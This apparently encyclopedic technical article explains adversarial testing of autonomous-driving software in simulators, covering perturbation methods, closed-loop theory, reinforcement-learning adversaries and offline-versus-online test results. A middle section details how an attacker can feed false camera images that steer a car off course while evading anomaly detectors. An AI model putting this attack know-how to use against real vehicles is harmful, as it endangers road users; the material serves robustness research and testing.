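# Simulator-in-the-loop adversarial testing of autonomous vehicles

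## The driving system as a feedback loop, and where a perturbation enters it

Simulator-in-the-loop adversarial testing evaluates the software that drives autonomous vehicles. A tester connects the software to a driving simulator, alters the simulated camera's images, and measures how the simulated car responds, such as whether it leaves its lane or runs a stop sign. The testing is adversarial because the tester chooses the changes to cause errors, rather than waiting for rain or glare to cause them. The method combines two older fields, research on adversarial examples, which began with classifiers of still images, and control engineering, which studies machines whose outputs feed back into their inputs.

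A car that steers by camera is part of a feedback loop. Each steering command moves the car, the car's new position determines the next image, and that image determines the next steering command. A test on recorded video, called an open-loop or offline test, omits this feedback because the footage stays the same whatever the software outputs. In a closed-loop test, the system's own actions determine its next inputs.

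### One cycle of the loop

Simulated time advances in short steps, numbered $t$. At the start of a step the simulator holds the vehicle state: position, heading, speed and whatever else determines the motion. From that state it renders the image that a camera on the car would deliver. The driving software turns the image into a command for steering, throttle and brake. A model of the vehicle's dynamics, which control engineers call the plant, applies the command for the length of one step and yields a new state. From the new state the simulator renders a new image, and the cycle repeats. In symbols:

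$$z_t = G(x_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(z_t + \delta_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vehicle state, $G$ renders an image from that state, and $z_t$ is the image. The vehicle dynamics are $f$, and $\pi$ is the driving software, meaning everything between the image and the command $u_t$. The perturbation $\delta_t$ is an array of the same shape as the image and holds the amount the tester adds to each pixel value. In an undisturbed drive, $\delta_t$ is zero and the three equations reduce to $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(G(x_t)))$. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-based closed-loop system the same way, in different notation.

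Suppose the tester perturbs only the first image. The perturbation $\delta_0$ changes the command $u_0$, so the car reaches a slightly different state $x_1$. The next image, $z_1 = G(x_1)$, then differs from the one in an undisturbed drive, even though the tester did not perturb it. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a common setting, a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 67 centimetres per step, so one bad command initially causes only a small deviation. The outcome depends on whether later commands correct the deviation, as lane-keeping software tends to do, or add to it.

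The equations above are simplified in two places. First, an image depends on the surroundings as well as the car, so *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) writes it as a function of both the state and the environment. Here, other traffic is part of $x_t$ and the fixed scenery is part of $G$. Second, driving software has memory. An object tracker, for example, combines detections from many frames. That memory can also go into $x_t$, but the state then contains more than the car's motion.

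The dynamics $f$ help determine whether a perception error causes a driving failure. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the braking distance, the limits on steering and acceleration, and the camera's mounting position as parts of the vehicle model that a test has to include. The paper's simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour, so missing a stop sign at 40 metres does no harm if the software detects it at 20.

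Testers use a simulator because of $G$. Physics gives workable equations for a car's motion, but Geng and colleagues point out that no interpretable equation maps a physical state to a camera image. A renderer can still compute the image for any particular state, so a tester can run the loop even though they can't solve it on paper.

Much of this research uses CARLA (Car Learning to Act), an open-source simulator built on a game engine (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). A server renders the scene and computes the physics, and a client program sends steering, throttle and brake commands and receives sensor readings. The client can also reset the simulation, place the car at a chosen starting point, set the weather, and read the car's exact position and speed, its collisions, and how far it has strayed onto a sidewalk or into a wrong-way lane. A tester can therefore run a drive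 with and without a perturbation from the same starting point, and can feed the true state to the scoring program or to the perturbation generator, the program that computes $\delta_t$. CARLA was still a standard research platform in 2026, when *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used version 0.9.15. *CARJAN* (2025), which builds traffic scenarios on the same version, reports that scenarios take a lot of code and that small scripting errors can crash the simulator without a clear diagnosis. Other studies use the simpler Udacity simulator or SVL, a simulator made for complete driving systems. The self-driving company Waabi, in *ADV3D* (2023), rebuilt recorded highway drives as three-dimensional scenes and simulated LiDAR, a laser scanner, instead of a camera.

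*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software's output before computing the next step. Even a slow perturbation generator can work in this mode, because its computation takes up no simulated time. A successful attack therefore does not show that the generator could keep pace with a moving car.

### Adversarial perturbations and the limit on their size

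*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. "Small" needs a definition, because a tester who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of a different road. The usual limit is the max norm, $\lVert \delta_t \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after a change in which $\varepsilon$ equals the smallest step that an eight-bit image can record. Driving studies often allow larger changes, so an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without its $\varepsilon$. In *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles*, for example,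 Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2021) scaled their perturbations by 10 or 20 on a range of 0 to 255 and clipped the results to that range.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also gave the field its simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z J\big)$$

$J$ is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse for the user. The gradient $\nabla_z J$ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower $J$. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, shifting each pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $J$. This takes a single backward pass through the network. To push the model towards a particular wrong answer, the tester makes $J$ the error relative to that answer and subtracts the step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method is meant to be fast,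 not optimal. Several smaller steps on the same image usually do more damage.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of invisible changes to the number of pixels in an image. Take a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$. If every input shifts by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. As images get larger, $n$ grows while the limit $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. A driving network that takes colour images of 160 by 320 pixels has 153,600 inputs, so if it were linear, a change of 1/255 in each would move the output by about 600 times the average weight magnitude. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same reasoning to apply. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average because its contributions cancel, so a careful test includes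 a run with random noise at the same $\varepsilon$.

The formula must be adapted for a moving car because a classifier's $J$ compares the output with a correct label, and a live drive has no recorded human steering angle to serve as one. Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Driving*, drop the label. If $y$ is the steering output, from −1 for left to 1 for right, they set $J = y$ to push the car right and $J = -y$ to push it left. They measure the deviation from the network's own undisturbed output, assuming that the network already drives reasonably well.

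A tester can compute the gradient directly only with white-box access, which means access to the tested model's parameters and gradients. A black-box tester, who has access only to the model's outputs, can estimate the gradient by feeding in slightly different images and comparing the outputs, which takes many queries. Alternatively, the tester can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the tested model. Sahu and colleagues set a stricter condition, under which the attacker may not query the driving software at all.

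In a closed loop, however, white-box access to the network gives a tester only the effect of the current image on the current command. The effect of $\delta_0$ on the state two steps later passes through the dynamics, the renderer, the network and the dynamics again, and game engines do not ordinarily provide the renderer's derivative. Methods that target where the car ends up therefore tend to learn from trial drives, even when the tester has full access to the network.

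A tester can also change the scene instead of editing the image directly, for example by putting a patch on a stop sign or altering the shape of the vehicle ahead. This change enters inside $G$, so the image becomes $z_t = G_\theta(x_t)$, where $\theta$ describes the altered object. The object itself stays the same as the car approaches, but its pixels in the image change.

### What lies between the image and the outcome

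The symbol $\pi$ can stand for either a modular system or an end-to-end driving model. A modular system divides driving among several components. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, lists the usual ones as perception, which finds objects and lanes; localisation, which finds the car's own position; prediction, which estimates where others will move; planning, which chooses a path; and a controller, which turns that path into steering and braking. An end-to-end model is one network that maps sensor input directly to steering commands or a planned path. The survey reported that industry used end-to-end models only for demonstrations. That is now out of date, and Sahu and colleagues describe a shift from modular towards end-to-end designs.

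A perturbation affects steering more directly in an end-to-end model that outputs steering than in a modular system. In the end-to-end model, changing the output changes the steering command. In a modular system, a perception error must first get through the tracker, the planner and the controller. Shen and colleagues give two ordinary reasons it may not, which are that the missed object is still far away or that the tracker keeps track of the object through the missed detections.

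This is why a component-level result, which measures one module's error, is distinguished from a system-level result, which measures what the whole vehicle does. Wang and colleagues obtained both for stop signs bearing adversarial patches. One detector, YOLO v2, missed the patched sign 71.2 percent of the time, averaged over nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres, yet the simulated car stopped in all ten runs at each of three speeds. The averaging partly explains this, because it includes distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 did not detect the unaltered sign either. The same calculation on the paper's figures gives the unaltered sign a miss rate of about 66 percent, so most of the patch's apparent success was due to distance.

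Some measures fall between the two levels. *ADV3D* reports jerk and sideways acceleration both for the path the planner proposes and for the path the vehicle drives, but only the values for the driven path are system-level results.

### Four test designs that share a name

Researchers use "closed-loop" and "online" for quite different tests. *ADV3D* calls its attack closed-loop because it scores every candidate shape in a simulated drive, though the shape stays constant during the drive. Wu and colleagues call an attack online if it runs while the vehicle is driving, whether they recompute the perturbation for every frame or prepare it beforehand from a driving record. Classifying the designs by what information goes into the perturbation and whether the test lets the car react distinguishes them better than these labels do.

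| Design | Information behind the perturbation | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded-image test | Recorded images, often with the human driver's steering as a label | Component-level error on each frame |
| 2. Designed on recordings, tested in a drive | Recorded images or a logged trajectory; nothing from the simulated drive | System-level effect of a perturbation made without regard to the loop |
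| 3. Optimised over drives, fixed per run | Scores of earlier simulated drives | System-level effect of the best constant perturbation found |
| 4. Chosen per step | The current image, or a measured or estimated vehicle state | System-level effect of a perturbation that follows the car |

In a recorded-image test, the tester cuts a drive into frames, perturbs each one, and compares the system's output with its output on the original frame or with the human driver's action, without using the dynamics $f$. The test needs few resources and is exactly repeatable, and each frame can have a correct answer. But it does not show whether an error on one frame would have put the car off the road, or whether the car would have reached the position from which the next frame was taken.

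A tester can design a perturbation on recordings and then try it in a simulated drive. Wu and his co-authors computed a single pattern from a driving record and added it to every frame. *ADV3D* used this approach as a baseline, searching for a harmful vehicle shape along the recorded trajectory and then letting the driving software control the car in the presence of that shape. The car can react during such a test, but the perturbation is designed without taking its reactions into account.

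*ADV3D*'s main method moves the search itself into the simulator. It looks for the shape that maximises a cost summed over a whole rollout (one complete simulated drive),

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t ,$$

with a budget of 100 trials per scenario. Each trial shows how the software responded, so the search takes the loop into account. During the drive, however, nothing about the shape depends on what the car does. The cost $C_t$ also adds up detection errors, prediction errors and the discomfort of the planned path, so the search rewards component-level damage as well as bad driving.

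In the per-step design, a function $g$ computes a new perturbation at every step, either from the current image, $\delta_t = g(z_t)$, or from an estimate of the state, $\delta_t = g(\hat{x}_t)$, within the same limit $\varepsilon$. If the car drifts left, the next perturbation can take the drift into account. Wu and his co-authors use this design when they apply the gradient sign frame by frame. Yoon and colleagues also use it, with a generator that estimates the state from the sequence of images because the car's speed cannot be determined from a single image. A per-step generator can also skip steps. *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses a separate decision rule, based on the state estimate, to determine when to perturb.

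A generator can choose a perturbation at each step without planning ahead. The gradient-sign generator, for example, maximises the current steering error and ignores where the car will be a second later. Yoon and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning (trial and reward over many simulated runs), so it responds to the vehicle as it moves and also aims at a later outcome. Some tests are borderline cases. Sahu and colleagues blur or distort each image as it arrives, so the perturbation depends on the current frame but is not aimed at the particular driving software under test.

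In the strict sense, simulator-in-the-loop adversarial testing means the per-step design, and the other three designs serve as comparisons. If a per-step perturbation takes a car off the road, the network may simply err on any perturbed image of that kind, which a recorded-image test would show. A pattern prepared from old footage, or a constant one tuned over a few dozen drives, might also have done as much harm. To attribute the result to updating the perturbation as the car moves, a tester has to show that the per-step perturbation does more harm than a constant one with the same kind of change, the same size limit and a comparable number of trial drives. This condition is hard to meet across separate papers, because nobody has a way to convert a limit on pixel values into a limit on the shape of a truck.

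## What theory says about a perturbation that follows the vehicle's state

Part of the comparison between constant and per-step perturbations needs no simulator. A sequence that the tester fixes before the drive is a special case of a rule $\delta_t = g(t, x_t)$, which computes each perturbation from the time and the vehicle state. It is the case in which $g$ ignores the state. The set of rules therefore contains every fixed sequence, and under the same size limit $\varepsilon$ the best rule can never do less harm than the best sequence:

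$$\max_{\delta_0,\dots,\delta_{T-1}} \mathbb{E}[D] \;\le\; \max_{g}\, \mathbb{E}[D]$$

$D$ is the damage in one drive, such as the car's largest distance from the lane centre, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over whatever varies between drives, such as the starting position or sensor noise.

The inequality compares only the best rule with the best fixed sequence. A well-planned fixed sequence can beat a gradient-sign generator, which does not plan ahead. The inequality also requires the rule to take time as an input. If the car passes through the same state twice, a rule that depends only on the state cannot push left the first time and right the second, but a fixed sequence can.

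### When following the state adds nothing

Suppose the simulator has no randomness and the tester knows the exact starting state. The tester can run the best state-dependent rule once, record the perturbation at each step, and replay the recording from the same start. The first image is the same in both runs, so the first command and every later state are the same too. This fixed sequence therefore does exactly as much harm as the rule. *Time-Inconsistent Mean-Field Stochastic LQ Problem* (2016) notes that in deterministic control problems generally, every later state is a function of the initial state and the time, so a closed-loop control is in effect an open-loop one.

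A per-step attack that succeeds from one start in a noiseless simulator therefore does not show that feedback mattered. A tester can check by replaying the recorded perturbations from a slightly different starting position. If the replay still takes the car off the road, making the perturbation follow the car's state added little.

Feedback has an advantage over a fixed sequence when something is uncertain, such as the starting state, the noise or the behaviour of other traffic. It also compares well with a sequence designed without considering the dynamics, such as one prepared on recorded footage. In a noiseless simulator with a known starting state, however, a better-planned fixed sequence would do as well as feedback.

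Control theorists have studied how much feedback can improve on open-loop control, usually for controllers that stabilise a system. An attacker is mathematically a controller with a different goal, so their results are a rough guide. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* measures control by how far it reduces the entropy, or disorder, of the system's state. It proves that each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best open-loop control. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) shows that in a low-information regime, such as when measurement noise is large, no policy beats open-loop control by more than a constant, however long the run. In the classical linear problem, the advantage grows with the length of the run. A generator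 with a poor estimate of the car's state may likewise gain little from following that state.

Elaborate feedback can also add little when noise is very small. *On the Search for Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a controller that follows a planned sequence of inputs, corrects deviations linearly, and replans when they become large. Its cost exceeds the optimum by an amount on the order of the fourth power of the noise level. However, these results describe control inputs that have the same effect wherever the system is. A pixel pattern computed for one image may have a much weaker effect on an image taken half a metre to the side.

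### A lane-keeping example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Let $e_t$ be the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre. At each step the software removes a fifth of the offset that it perceives. A perturbed image makes the car appear $b_t$ metres further left than it is, so the software perceives $e_t - b_t$ and the car moves to

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.2\,(e_t - b_t) = 0.8\,e_t + 0.2\,b_t .$$

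The car leaves its lane when its offset reaches 0.85 metres. A perturbation within the limit can cause a bias of at most 1.0 metre. Without a perturbation, $b_t$ is zero and any offset shrinks by a fifth at each step.

A tester who recomputes the perturbation for every image gets the full bias each time. A car that starts at the lane centre is then $1 - 0.8^t$ metres off centre after $t$ steps. The offset is 0.83 metres after eight steps and 0.87 after nine, so the car departs at step 9.

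Suppose the tester computes one pattern for the image seen from the lane centre and adds it to every frame. As the pattern pushes the car away from the centre, the image changes and the pattern works less well. Let its effect be $b = 1 - e/0.8$, which is 1.0 metre at the centre and zero at 0.8 metres. The update becomes $e_{t+1} = 0.55\,e_t + 0.2$, and the car settles at 0.44 metres, well inside its lane.

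A more careful designer uses the dynamics to predict the car's path, $e^*_t = 1 - 0.8^t$, and computes each pattern for the image expected at that step. If the car starts at the centre, each pattern is applied to the image it was computed for, and the car departs at step 9, as it does with the recomputed perturbation.

But suppose the car starts 0.3 metres to the left, at $e = -0.3$. Each pattern now meets an image taken from the wrong place, and its effect is $1 - |e^* - e|/0.8$, or zero once the mismatch exceeds 0.8 metres. Writing $m = e^* - e$ for the mismatch gives

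$$m_{t+1} = 0.8\,m_t + 0.2\,\frac{m_t}{0.8} = 1.05\,m_t .$$

At each step, the steering removes a fifth of the mismatch but the lost bias adds a quarter, so the mismatch grows by 5 percent. The car reaches a maximum of 0.40 metres to the right at step 10, then moves back. By step 21 the patterns have lost all effect, and the car returns to the centre. From the same start, the recomputed perturbation causes departure at step 10.

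| Perturbation | Car starts at the lane centre | Car starts 0.3 m to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed for each image | Departs at step 9 | Departs at step 10 |
| Planned for the expected path | Departs at step 9 | Peaks at 0.40 m, returns to the centre |
| Made for the lane-centre image | Settles at 0.44 m | Settles at 0.44 m |

The planned sequence fails because its patterns lose their effect after a small change of viewpoint. If a pattern kept some effect up to 1.25 metres from its intended position instead of 0.8, the mismatch would shrink by 4 percent a step, and the planned sequence would take the car out of its lane at step 20 despite the wrong start. The advantage of a recomputed perturbation over a planned one therefore depends on how quickly patterns lose their effect as the view changes, which can only be measured by experiment on the driving software.

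The tester recomputes the perturbation at every step, always targeting the same bias of 1.0 metre. The tester does not need to know the car's position to choose this bias, and needs only the current image to find the pixels that produce it.

### Staying undetected while the car drifts

In the example, the car appears to jump a metre sideways in the first step. No car moves like that, so a monitor that compares the camera readings with a model of the car's motion would raise an alarm. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, analyse how far an attacker can push a system without causing such an alarm. They use the plant model

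$$x_{t+1} = f_0(x_t) + B u_t + w_t, \qquad z_t = G(x_t),$$

where $f_0$ is the plant's motion without any control input, $B$ turns the command $u_t$ into a change of state, and $w_t$ is random disturbance. The controller receives the image $z_t$ and noisy readings from other sensors, such as a heading sensor. It may be an end-to-end network or a modular system.

The analysis assumes that, without noise or an attack, the controller returns the plant to its operating point (the lane centre, for lane keeping) exponentially fast from anywhere nearby. Otherwise, an attacker could simply wait for the system to fail. The analysis also assumes that a perception network estimates the relevant part of the state with a bounded error near the operating point. An anomaly detector receives these estimates along with the other sensor readings.

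Their attacker is much stronger than a tester with a pixel limit. The attacker knows the plant's dynamics, can replace the whole camera image, and may have to falsify other sensors. The risk of detection constrains the attacker, but the change to the image has no bound.

A detector that guesses at random raises alarms equally often with and without an attack. Khazraei and his co-authors call an attack strictly stealthy if no possible detector does better than that. In the weaker version, no detector's alarm rate under attack exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than a small margin, here written $\eta$. Control researchers have usually defined stealth relative to one type of detector, as *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out in proposing its own detector-independent definition. To prove stealth against all detectors, Khazraei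 and colleagues compare the probability distribution $Q$ of everything the detector receives under attack with its distribution $P$ in normal operation. The attack meets the margin if

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \le \ln \frac{1}{1-\eta^2},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how well data drawn from $Q$ can be told apart from data drawn from $P$. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the divergence over the entire attack must stay below about 0.01.

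The attack gives the controller images that correspond to a false vehicle state. The controller steers this false state towards the lane centre, so the images look like those from an ordinary drive. The true state differs from the false one by a gap $s$, which the controller cannot detect and therefore does not correct.

Instability matters because nothing corrects the gap between the true and false states, so the gap develops as the plant would without a controller. An inverted pendulum falls over when nobody balances it, so a tiny gap grows until the true pendulum is far from upright while the false one still appears balanced. In a plant that settles on its own, the gap would fade. Khazraei and his co-authors say that such stability can protect a system, though they leave the formal analysis to other work.

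Fast closed-loop convergence, usually a sign of good control, can help the attacker. When the attack begins, the false state differs slightly from the state in an undisturbed drive, and this difference is the evidence available to a detector. The controller removes the difference as it would any other disturbance. The faster it does so, the less evidence accumulates and the stronger the guarantee of stealth. In the result for a linear plant with linear feedback, accurate perception has a similar effect. A large perception error can remove the stealth guarantee, but it is a poor defence because it also makes ordinary driving worse.

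The attacker's knowledge of the state affects how consistent the false images are. If the attacker can estimate the true state exactly and the theorem's other conditions hold, a small enough initial gap makes $\eta$ as close to zero as the attacker likes. Estimation errors make the false motion slightly wrong at each step and weaken the guarantee. An attacker who knows only the dynamics faces stricter conditions. In a nonlinear plant, how the gap should evolve depends on where the car is, and the error from not knowing this grows with distance from the operating point. A larger deviation therefore carries a greater risk of detection.

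For a linear plant, the two cases coincide. If $f_0(x) = Ax$, then

$$f_0(x) - f_0(x - s) = Ax - A(x - s) = As .$$

The state $x$ cancels, so the gap develops the same way wherever the car is, and an estimate of the state doesn't help the attacker plan it. The attacker can plan the gap before the drive, but each false image must still match the car's current view shifted by that gap. As in the lane-keeping example, the attacker may therefore be able to plan the bias in advance but not the pixels. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) studies the same choice in continuous time. It derives optimal attacks for deterministic and adaptive information structures, which roughly correspond to attacks planned in advance and attacks that respond to what the attacker observes.

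Khazraei and his co-authors tested their results on simulations of an inverted pendulum and a car keeping its lane at 25 metres per second. For the pendulum, the detector's error signal grew as the attacker's estimate got worse, as the theory predicts. In the driving simulation, a network trained by reinforcement learning steered the car using images and a heading sensor. The attack moved the car off the lane centre in either direction. Over 1,000 runs, two standard detectors, each set to a 5 percent false-alarm rate, raised alarms as often during the attack as before it.

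A car's sideways motion is much less unstable than a pendulum's. In the linear model of the car, every eigenvalue equals one, so a gap grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially. For instance, a heading gap of a thousandth of a radian moves a car travelling at 25 metres per second sideways by 2.5 centimetres per second. A larger initial gap moves the car sideways faster but gives the detector more evidence.

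The theorems give sufficient conditions for a stealthy attack, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable, as Khazraei and his co-authors note. The theorems also establish only that suitable false images exist, not how to compute them, so a tester can't use them to determine what a perturbation within a given $\varepsilon$ can do.

### The adversary's own decision problem

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem with a limit on the size of each perturbation. They describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in state $x$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R$ and moves to a next state $x'$ with probability $p(x' \mid x, a)$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) added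 an adversary that replaces the agent's observation with a false one, $\hat{x}$, from a permitted set $\mathcal{B}(x)$ around the true state. The true state does not change, just as altering a camera image does not move the car.

Once the tester has fixed the agent's policy, the agent is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary observes the true state and chooses the false observation that the agent receives. Its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This is a Markov decision process, and under mild conditions every such process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The worst-case adversary can therefore choose each perturbation from the current state, but finding the best choices requires solving a sequential decision problem. In driving, the state must include any memory that the software keeps, such as the tracks of earlier detections.

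The total reward $V(x)$ that the agent can expect under this adversary satisfies

$$V(x) = \min_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{x}) \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\,\big[R(x,a,x') + \gamma V(x')\big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any initial guess, converges to the correct $V$. Reachability analysis, which finds the states from which a failure can follow, uses similar backward recursions.

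A generator that maximises the error on each frame leaves out the term $\gamma V(x')$, the consequences of where the car goes next. This does no harm in the lane-keeping example, because the largest push now is also the best preparation for the largest push later, but it matters if the car has momentum. In another invented example, the car has a sideways speed $v$ and the software corrects both speed and offset, with $v_{t+1} = 0.8\,v_t - 0.2\,(e_t - b_t)$ and $e_{t+1} = e_t + v_{t+1}$. From rest at the centre, a constant bias of 1.0 metre takes the car to 1.48 metres before it settles at 1.0. An adversary that reverses the bias at that peak takes the car to 2.16 metres on the other side by step 12, much as well-timed pushes send a child on a swing higher. But reversing the bias at the peak reduces the next offset from 1.46 to 1.06 metres, so a generator that maximises the next offset would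 never do it.

The usual example in the literature is a grid of cells with a goal and several traps. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Zhang, Chen and colleagues computed an agent's optimal policy exactly, without a neural network, and let an adversary shift the observed position by one cell. The optimal adversary made the agent hit a trap repeatedly. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they call frame-by-frame attacks myopic. Such attacks keep the agent from its best current action, whereas the strongest adversary leads it towards a trap.

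The agent in the grid had no perception network to fool, so its policy caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with memory against the same adversary, and it earned close to the full reward.

They also trained adversaries against simulated walking robots, using trial runs without access to the tested network's gradients. The robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. The table gives their average reward over 50 runs, with the same limit on each sensor value in every attack.

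| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action at each step | Lowest estimated long-run value | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

An attack that maximises the change in action ignores later steps. The value-based attack chooses the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated long-run value. However, that estimate comes from runs without an attack, as if the adversary would stop after one step. The learned adversary accounts for its own later perturbations. It made Ant and HalfCheetah move backwards, while the value-based attack mostly brought them to a halt.

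The comparison somewhat favors the value-based and learned attacks, because Zhang and colleagues tried several settings for each and reported the most damaging. That extra search may explain a small difference like Hopper's, but probably not Ant's. The 2020 experiments gave a similar result with a different Walker2d agent, which earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack. Changing its actions as much as possible reduced the reward to 4,469, hardly lower than the 4,480 it earned under random noise, while the value-based attack reduced it to 914.

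*Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) takes the opposite view, arguing that if the tested policy is optimal, maximising the divergence between the perturbed and unperturbed policies at each step is enough to find the optimal perturbation. The argument relies on a soft-max relation between the policy's action probabilities and the long-run values of the actions, which means the probabilities already contain information about later consequences. The paper says that policies are often optimal by the time they are tested, but this is doubtful for a driving network trained to imitate human steering, because its output need not reflect the long-run value of its actions.

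Error on individual frames can still be used to bound the damage. Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss of reward is at most a constant times the largest change a perturbation can make to the action probabilities in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest single reward, but no loss can exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 1 percent. For a network that outputs a single steering angle rather than a distribution, any change in the angle counts as 100 percent unless the tester first adds random noise to the output.

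*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that any planning algorithm can compute the adversary's optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the decision problem, and that an attacker who doesn't know the dynamics can learn the attack by simulated interaction. But with camera images the problem is enormous, so it can still be hard to solve. The robots in the table have between 11 and 111 sensor values, a tiny fraction of the number in a camera image.

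Sun and colleagues measured the consequences on Atari games, in which the agent sees the screen. Training an adversary directly on the pixels is optimal in theory, but the training did not converge to a good attack, and an agent that had won Pong by the full 21 points still won by 20. A shortsighted attack, which lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action frame by frame, made the agent lose by 10 points on average.

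In their remedy, a learned "director" chooses how the agent's action should change, taking the whole game into account, and an "actor" uses the network's gradients to find the pixels that produce this change. After the same number of training steps, the agent under this attack lost Pong by 21 points, the worst possible result. For a driving network with one steering output, the director would have to choose only one number per step. The method needs white-box access, and on HalfCheetah it did less damage than the adversary trained directly on the 17 sensor values. The generator that Yoon and his co-authors trained is a learned adversary for driving.

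The choice of adversary can change how robust a system appears. Sun and colleagues also attacked an Ant agent that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations. The agent looked reasonably robust against the directly trained adversary, earning 2,511 compared with 4,292 without an attack, but it earned −1,296 against the director and actor under the same limit on the perturbation. A simulated attack that fails gives only an upper bound on how well the system would do against the worst perturbation, and that bound can be far too high if the adversary is weak.

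## The same component tested on recorded images and in the loop

Recorded-image tests are easy to run, so researchers have checked whether their results predict how a car drives by testing the same component on recorded images and in the loop. The two best-known comparisons cover steering networks in ordinary driving, without an adversary, and stop-sign detectors facing adversarial patches that stay fixed during each run. They show that a component's error is only loosely related to what the car does. Neither recomputes a perturbation as the car moves, so they can't show whether a per-step attack does more harm than a constant one.

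### Steering networks without an attacker

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks that predict a steering angle from front-camera images. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) added a third. The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition held by the online school Udacity. They were trained on about 34,000 images of real roads, and their average errors on a separate real video were between 0.9 and 1.4 degrees.

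Each scenario fixed 32 attributes of a drive in the commercial simulator PreScan, such as the road's shape, the weather and the speed. For the offline test, PreScan's autopilot drove the scenario while the simulator recorded the images and the autopilot's steering angles. The network then predicted an angle for each image, and the offline score was the average absolute difference from the autopilot's angle. For the online test, the network steered the car through the same scenario, and the score was the car's largest distance from the lane centre. An average error of 2.5 degrees or more counted as an offline failure, and a distance of about one metre or more counted as a violation.

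| Study and network | Scenarios | Passed both tests | Violation missed offline | Failed both tests | Large offline error, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Autumn | 50 | 4 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 2019, Chauffeur | 50 | 9 | 17 | 24 | 0 |
| 2021, Autumn | 90 | 13 | 40 | 36 | 1 |
| 2021, Chauffeur | 90 | 18 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| 2021, Komanda | 90 | 13 | 53 | 23 | 1 |

In the 2021 study, offline testing missed 150 of 224 violations. Of the 76 drives with a large offline error, 74 ended in a violation. The other two were borderline cases, which Ul Haq and colleagues attribute to short roads that ended before the car had drifted far enough to cause a violation. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that large errors "always" led to violations.

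The second result is weaker than it sounds, because these networks drove badly in PreScan whatever their offline score, committing a violation in 83 percent of the 2021 drives. If offline error had been unrelated to violations, about 64 of those 76 drives would still have ended in one. Some of the bad driving may also come from the simulated images. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated sequences to real ones with similar steering, Chauffeur's average error differed by more than 2.5 degrees in about a third of the pairs, and it was always larger on the simulated images.

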